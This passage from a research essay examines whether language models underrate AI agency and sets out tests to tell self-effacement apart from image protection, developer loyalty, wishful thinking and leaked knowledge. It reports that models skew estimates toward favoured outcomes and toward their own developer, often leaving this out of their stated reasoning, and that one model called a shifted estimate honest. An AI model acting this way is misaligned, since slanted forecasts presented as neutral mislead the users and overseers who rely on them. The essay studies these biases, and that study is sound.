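The design needs many questions. If the errors on single questions have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100 independent questions per cell give each average a standard error of 2 points. The full formula for S combines four averages, which doubles the standard error to 4. An S of 12 would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but an S of 5 easily could. Questions about AI also tend to share one underlying trend, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

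Old data can look like self-effacement in this test. It affects forecasts most where things have changed fastest since the knowledge cut-off, which may well be AI agency, so it isn't part of C. The researcher can reduce this problem by stating the current figures for all four cells in the questions. Unexpectedly fast progress is harder to deal with. If it raised the agency of AI by 12 points and left everything else unchanged, it would produce the same four errors as an S of 12. The researcher can check for this by giving people the same questions and information, because the surprise should affect their forecasts too.

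Another check is to give the model one invented record of results and attribute it to AI agents in one prompt and to contractors in another. Trabelsi and colleagues did a similar swap with job titles after finding that models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for matched non-AI jobs. They wanted to change only the word "AI", but too few titles in their data differed by that word alone. A researcher who writes the records can change just that word. The swap isolates the effect of the label, but an invented record has no outcome, so the swap can't show which forecast is better. The model may also have good reason to expect AI agents to improve faster than contractors with the same record.

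### When favouritism lowers a forecast

The subtraction assumes that favouritism affects forecasts of agency and value equally. That assumption fails if the model favours forecasts that make AI look good. Suppose the model has no self-effacement, but its favouritism adds 8 points to forecasts of AI's value and takes 4 points off forecasts of its agency, because independent machines sound threatening. The error for AI agency is then −5 − 4 = −9, and the error for AI value is −5 + 8 = +3. These are the same errors as before, so the subtraction again gives S = 12, although the true S is zero.

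A researcher can tell the two biases apart by asking the model to forecast both welcome and harmful independent action. Finishing a project unaided is welcome, and continuing to work for an hour after the client has said to stop is harmful, but both take some agency. Self-effacement should lower both forecasts, because it concerns what AI can do by itself. Image protection should lower only the forecast of harmful action, since a system that finishes its work makes AI look good.

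| Explanation | Error for welcome action | Error for harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Self-effacement, with ordinary favouritism | −5 + 8 − 12 = −9 | −5 + 8 − 12 = −9 |
| Image protection only | −5 + 8 = +3 | −5 − 4 = −9 |
| Self-effacement and image protection | −5 + 8 − 12 = −9 | −5 − 4 − 12 = −21 |

Welcome actions therefore give the better estimate of self-effacement. If image protection is the model's only bias, its error for welcome action equals its error for value (+3), and the estimate of S is correctly zero.

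A model that treats AI misbehaviour as unsafe content would also give low forecasts only for harmful actions. A model that predicts good behaviour from everyone would do the same, but it should underrate harmful actions by contractors too.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report general optimism in 14 of the 16 models they tested. They gave the models 60 scenarios from areas such as business and health, and asked separately for the probability that things would go well and the probability that they wouldn't. Their score, the skew, amounts to this:

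skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The skew shows whether a model gives high probabilities to whatever the question describes, which is different from expecting good outcomes. The paper interprets a positive skew as optimism, but the formula treats the probabilities of success and failure identically. A model that gives success 85% and failure 30% scores +15, and so does one that gives success 30% and failure 85%. GPT-5.4-mini had one of the highest scores, and it put both success and failure above 50% on average.

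This tendency still matters for agency forecasts because it can raise or lower all of them. People have it too. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of prediction markets, notes that describing a possibility explicitly raises its judged probability. A researcher can correct for the tendency by asking the model how likely the agents are to finish and how likely they are to fail to finish, then averaging the chances of finishing that the two answers imply. If the model gives 70% to finishing and 15% to failing, those chances are 70% and 85%, and the average is 77.5%.

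### The same action with different stakes

Besides how people feel about them, welcome and harmful actions can differ in how rare they are and how hard they are to predict. A stricter test keeps the action the same and changes its consequences. For example, the model could forecast whether an AI agent will finish a company's audit unaided. In one version, if the agent succeeds, the company will spend the savings on a clinic for its staff. In the other, it will dismiss the staff.

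Research on wishful thinking provides a method. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) gave four models scenarios about urn draws, a hurricane, football matches and quidditch, the Harry Potter sport. They told each model what share of simulated trials had produced an outcome, such as 50%, and asked how likely that outcome was. They also used five levels to vary how much the outcome would please or upset the person in the scenario.

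Without a role to play, the models stayed at the stated 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 on football and DeepSeek V3 on quidditch showed the clearest wishful thinking when they played a particular character. In that role, Claude's estimates averaged 66.5% for a very desirable result and 40% for a very undesirable one. In a second experiment with the urn, three of the ten models clearly showed the bias after the prompt said they felt "really hopeful" and told them to let the character's emotions guide them.

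This suggests that models don't engage in much wishful thinking by default. However, the prompt supplied the right answer, which made wishful thinking easy to avoid. Cho and Koshiyama found that the skew disappeared in all their models when a scenario stated the probability. A model forecasting AI agency rarely has a stated probability to repeat. *Crowds Believe in You* also describes the direct evidence for wishful thinking in people as more mixed than the idea's familiarity suggests.

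Models are much more biased when their answer itself has consequences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend in which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and otherwise to a bad one. In a second version, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below the threshold. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model would help the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

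The bias was at or near its highest when the only thing at stake was whether the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked, so it didn't require moral consequences.

A researcher could test for image protection by telling a model either that a newspaper will print its forecast or that only a scoring program will read it. A model that is protecting AI's image should give a lower forecast of harmful action when told about the newspaper. General caution might also lower the forecast, so the test needs questions about contractors as well. This test is closer to image protection than the football test is, because a published forecast about dangerous AI can change what readers think of AI, while a football fan's forecast doesn't change the score.

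### Whose system, and in which words

The researcher can also ask the same question about the model's own successor, a comparable system from a rival company and an unnamed system. If self-effacement lowers forecasts because the model treats itself as typical of AI, the forecasts should be lowest for its successor. If the denial covers all AI, the three forecasts should be equally low. A model that protects its developer should predict fewer harmful actions from its own successor than from the rival's system, but at least as many welcome ones.

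There is some evidence that a company's name can influence models' forecasts about AI. Betley and colleagues showed models a tweet in which the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence. They added a tag naming one AI company and asked how likely it was that any company would achieve this with language models. Because the question was about any company, the tag should have made no difference. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when it named Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly lower ones when it named Google. The models' reasoning mostly didn't mention this influence.

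Models from different companies differ in how loyal they are to their developers. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measures this loyalty in answers about news stories, on a scale where 1 means a model is entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to others, and −1 means the reverse. xAI's models scored 0.15. Because loyalty varies, an identity test on one company's models can't replace tests on other companies' models.

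A model may also have real information about its developer's record. To separate the effect of that information from loyalty, a researcher can tell the model that it is a different model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) did this with one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The models' preferences reversed to favour whichever company they were told was theirs. If a forecast for Claude's successor changes when the prompt tells Claude that it is a GPT model, the cause is the model's idea of who it is, because the facts about the two companies haven't changed.

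The last thing to vary is the wording of the forecast. One version can describe behaviour, such as "The system will keep working on the task, trying other methods when one fails", while the other describes a mind, such as "The system will want to finish the task and decide for itself how". If both versions use the same test of success, they should get the same estimate. A model that has learned only to deny minds would be expected to give a lower estimate for the mental version.

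Such a gap probably doesn't come from poor understanding of mental language, because safety training didn't impair models' reasoning about people's minds in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*.

The table shows where each explanation predicts forecasts that are too low.

| Explanation | Welcome and harmful action | Own successor and rival's system | Behavioural and mental wording |
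|---|---|---|---|
| General caution | Both, and for contractors too | Both | Both |
| Old data | Both, until the question states current figures | Both | Both |
| Self-effacement limited to minds | Both, if the wording is mental | Own successor, or both | Mental only |
| Self-effacement that includes behaviour | Both | Own successor, or both | Both |
| Protecting AI's image | Harmful only | Both | Both, perhaps more with mental wording |
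| Protecting the developer's image | Harmful only | Own successor only | Both, perhaps more with mental wording |

Some rows overlap, and a model can have several of these biases at once. The forecasts about contractors are the main way to tell general caution from self-effacement that includes behaviour, so a study that left them out would lose its most important comparison.

### Whether training is the cause

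Even a clear pattern of self-effacement wouldn't show that developers caused it. People have written for decades that computers only do what they're told, and a model could learn low expectations of AI agency from that writing. Prompts can reveal what a bias looks like, but every answer comes from the same training, so testing whether trained denials are the cause requires changing the training.

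Released models from different companies differ in data, size and methods as well as in their denials, so comparing them isn't enough. Comparing a base model with its finished version is better because both have the same pretraining. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 such pairs. Post-training lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. So post-training can strongly affect how high a model's probabilities are, and the direction depends on the model family.

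The figures for the two larger Llama base models are uncertain because those models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, compared with over 90% for most of the others. More importantly, post-training changes many things, including tone and reasoning, so the comparison can't show which change moved the probabilities.

Altering a model's internal activity, known as steering, has a similar problem. When Kim and colleagues used steering to weaken the denials, the models rated machines' minds higher than people do, and the steering may have changed the models' whole character.

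The comparison that would answer the question starts with several copies of one base model. Researchers would give them the same post-training except for the answers about AI:

- one copy learns to deny feelings, goals and independent action;
- one learns to deny only feelings, and describes what AI agents can do accurately;
- one learns accurate descriptions of AI agents, and says that whether AI has feelings is unsettled.

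The answers should match in length and in how modest they sound. Otherwise the first copy might just learn to be humble about everything. Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, so the researchers would repeat each run from several random starting points. They would then give every copy the four kinds of question.

Suppose S is 12 points in the copy with all the denials and 4 in the copy with none. The denials then account for 8 of the 12 points, and the other 4 come from something both copies share, such as training on human writing. If the copy that denies only feelings also has an S of 4, a developer can keep those denials without harming the forecasts. If its S is 12, denying feelings is enough to make a model underrate what AI will do.

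The closest available models for telling the two biases apart are the pairs that Ishikawa and colleagues trained to express or deny feelings. Their review of earlier work notes that GPT-4.1, after being trained to claim consciousness, expressed a wish for autonomy that was not in its training examples. This makes a link between feelings and agency more plausible. But wishing for autonomy is different from predicting it, and nobody appears to have given forecasting questions to the paired models or to the trained GPT-4.1. A result from one model family also might not hold in another, since Qwen and Llama models moved in opposite directions in Cho and Koshiyama's comparison.

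### Safeguards

The researchers should write the questions before anyone knows the answers, and score every question. This avoids the selection problem that made forecasts in CUSP look late.

Every comparison between prompts also needs a baseline, because models can change their answers when only the phrasing changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they rephrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. The difference between the two rates could be chance, so the 14.9% rate alone doesn't show gender bias.

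They then rechecked a published finding that a patient's gender and the style of the text influence two Llama models' medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than rephrasing did, and all five involved adding colourful language for the smaller model. When they increased the share of the text they rephrased from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. The baseline therefore has to change about as many words as the edit researchers are testing.

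For forecasts, the direction of a change is more useful than how often the answer changes. Yang and colleagues had a model label short biographies as a professor's or a nurse's. Switching the person's gender, in either direction, changed only 0.7 percentage points more labels than rephrasing did, but switching it to female shifted the model's internal scores towards "nurse" on average. Similarly, replacing "contractors" with "AI agents" might change a forecast by the same three points as rephrasing does, but lower it nearly every time, while rephrasing moves it up or down at random.

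The baseline can also be too strict. If a rephrasing accidentally changes the meaning, it produces a real change in the answer, and a small bias then looks no bigger than noise. A model may therefore be biased even if the measured effect doesn't exceed the baseline.

Researchers who use past events must also make sure that the model doesn't know what happened. News of AI results spreads widely, so leaked knowledge could shrink the errors for AI more than the errors for contractors and hide both biases. Telling the model to ignore later events may not help. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) tried this in *Fake Date Tests*, where three leading open-weight models forecast American interest rates, inflation and economic growth.

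In their first test, the researchers gave each model two prompts with the same recent economic figures. One had the true date, such as May 2005, and the other had the date February 2030. Both told the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, so the two forecasts should have been the same. The researchers collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 dates, and all three models failed. With the figures from November 2008, the models predicted lower growth, inflation and interest rates when they saw the true date, mostly because they recognised the start of a recession.

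A second test moved the limit to the date of the forecast. A model can then legitimately use what it knows about that time. It would have no such knowledge when forecasting in 2030, so its results on past events may not show how well it will forecast future ones. The models also failed this test. One forecast dated August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a model looked ahead. One of the three models gave different growth forecasts for different months of the year, and Eliseev and Seleznev warn that a model may react to a date for unexpected reasons.

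The method would also need changes before being used on AI. Interest rates can be 3% in both 2005 and 2030. But if a prompt includes AI records from 2024 and gives the year as 2035, a sensible forecaster will conclude that progress stopped for 11 years and expect little more. The two forecasts should then differ even if nothing has leaked. For AI agency, it is safer to use only events that happen after every model in the test has been trained.

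### Using model forecasts now

Someone who needs a forecast this week can't run these experiments but can use parts of them. The question should describe behaviour and state today's date, the latest results and what counts as success. The user can then ask in separate conversations whether the AI system will succeed and whether it will fail, and ask the same about a comparable human team with the same record. If the model expects the team to do much better, the user should ask for its reasons and check whether they are facts about the systems or general statements about what AI is.

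Leaving out information is better than asking a model to disregard it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that telling models to ignore a detail, such as a person's demographic group, didn't bring their decisions closer to those they made without it, and sometimes moved them further away. Showing the model its own answer to the prompt without the detail did work. A user who suspects that a model is loyal to a company can therefore remove the company's name, get a forecast, and compare it with the forecast that includes the name.

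A model's claim to be unbiased is weak evidence that it is. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 estimated a number of giraffe spots, and a good cause would benefit if the answer was below 40 million. The model started at 54 million, then called 48 million its honest answer "regardless of how the question is framed". It then lowered its estimate to 41 million and finally answered 36 million.

Assuming that models underrate AI agency and adding a fixed amount to every forecast could make some forecasts worse. Nobody has measured what that amount should be. In the invented figures above, adding 9 points would remove the self-effacing model's error on AI agency but raise its error on AI value from +3 to +12. For the model that only protects its image, it would do the same to forecasts of welcome action. Errors from old data also grow as the data get older, so no fixed amount could correct them for long.

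Warning the model about its bias isn't reliable either. When Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, about a third of its 10-point skew. This result comes from one model, and the warning was about optimism in general. A warning that models underrate AI agency could raise a forecast even if it wasn't too low, because the model may just be following the user's suggestion.

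Correcting a model's forecasts requires a record of its past errors. A user who has saved 50 forecasts from one model on one kind of question, and scored them all, can calculate the average error and how much the errors vary. If the forecasts were consistently too low, it is reasonable to raise the next one of that kind. The user shouldn't apply the correction to other kinds of question, and has to start a new record when the developer releases a new version.
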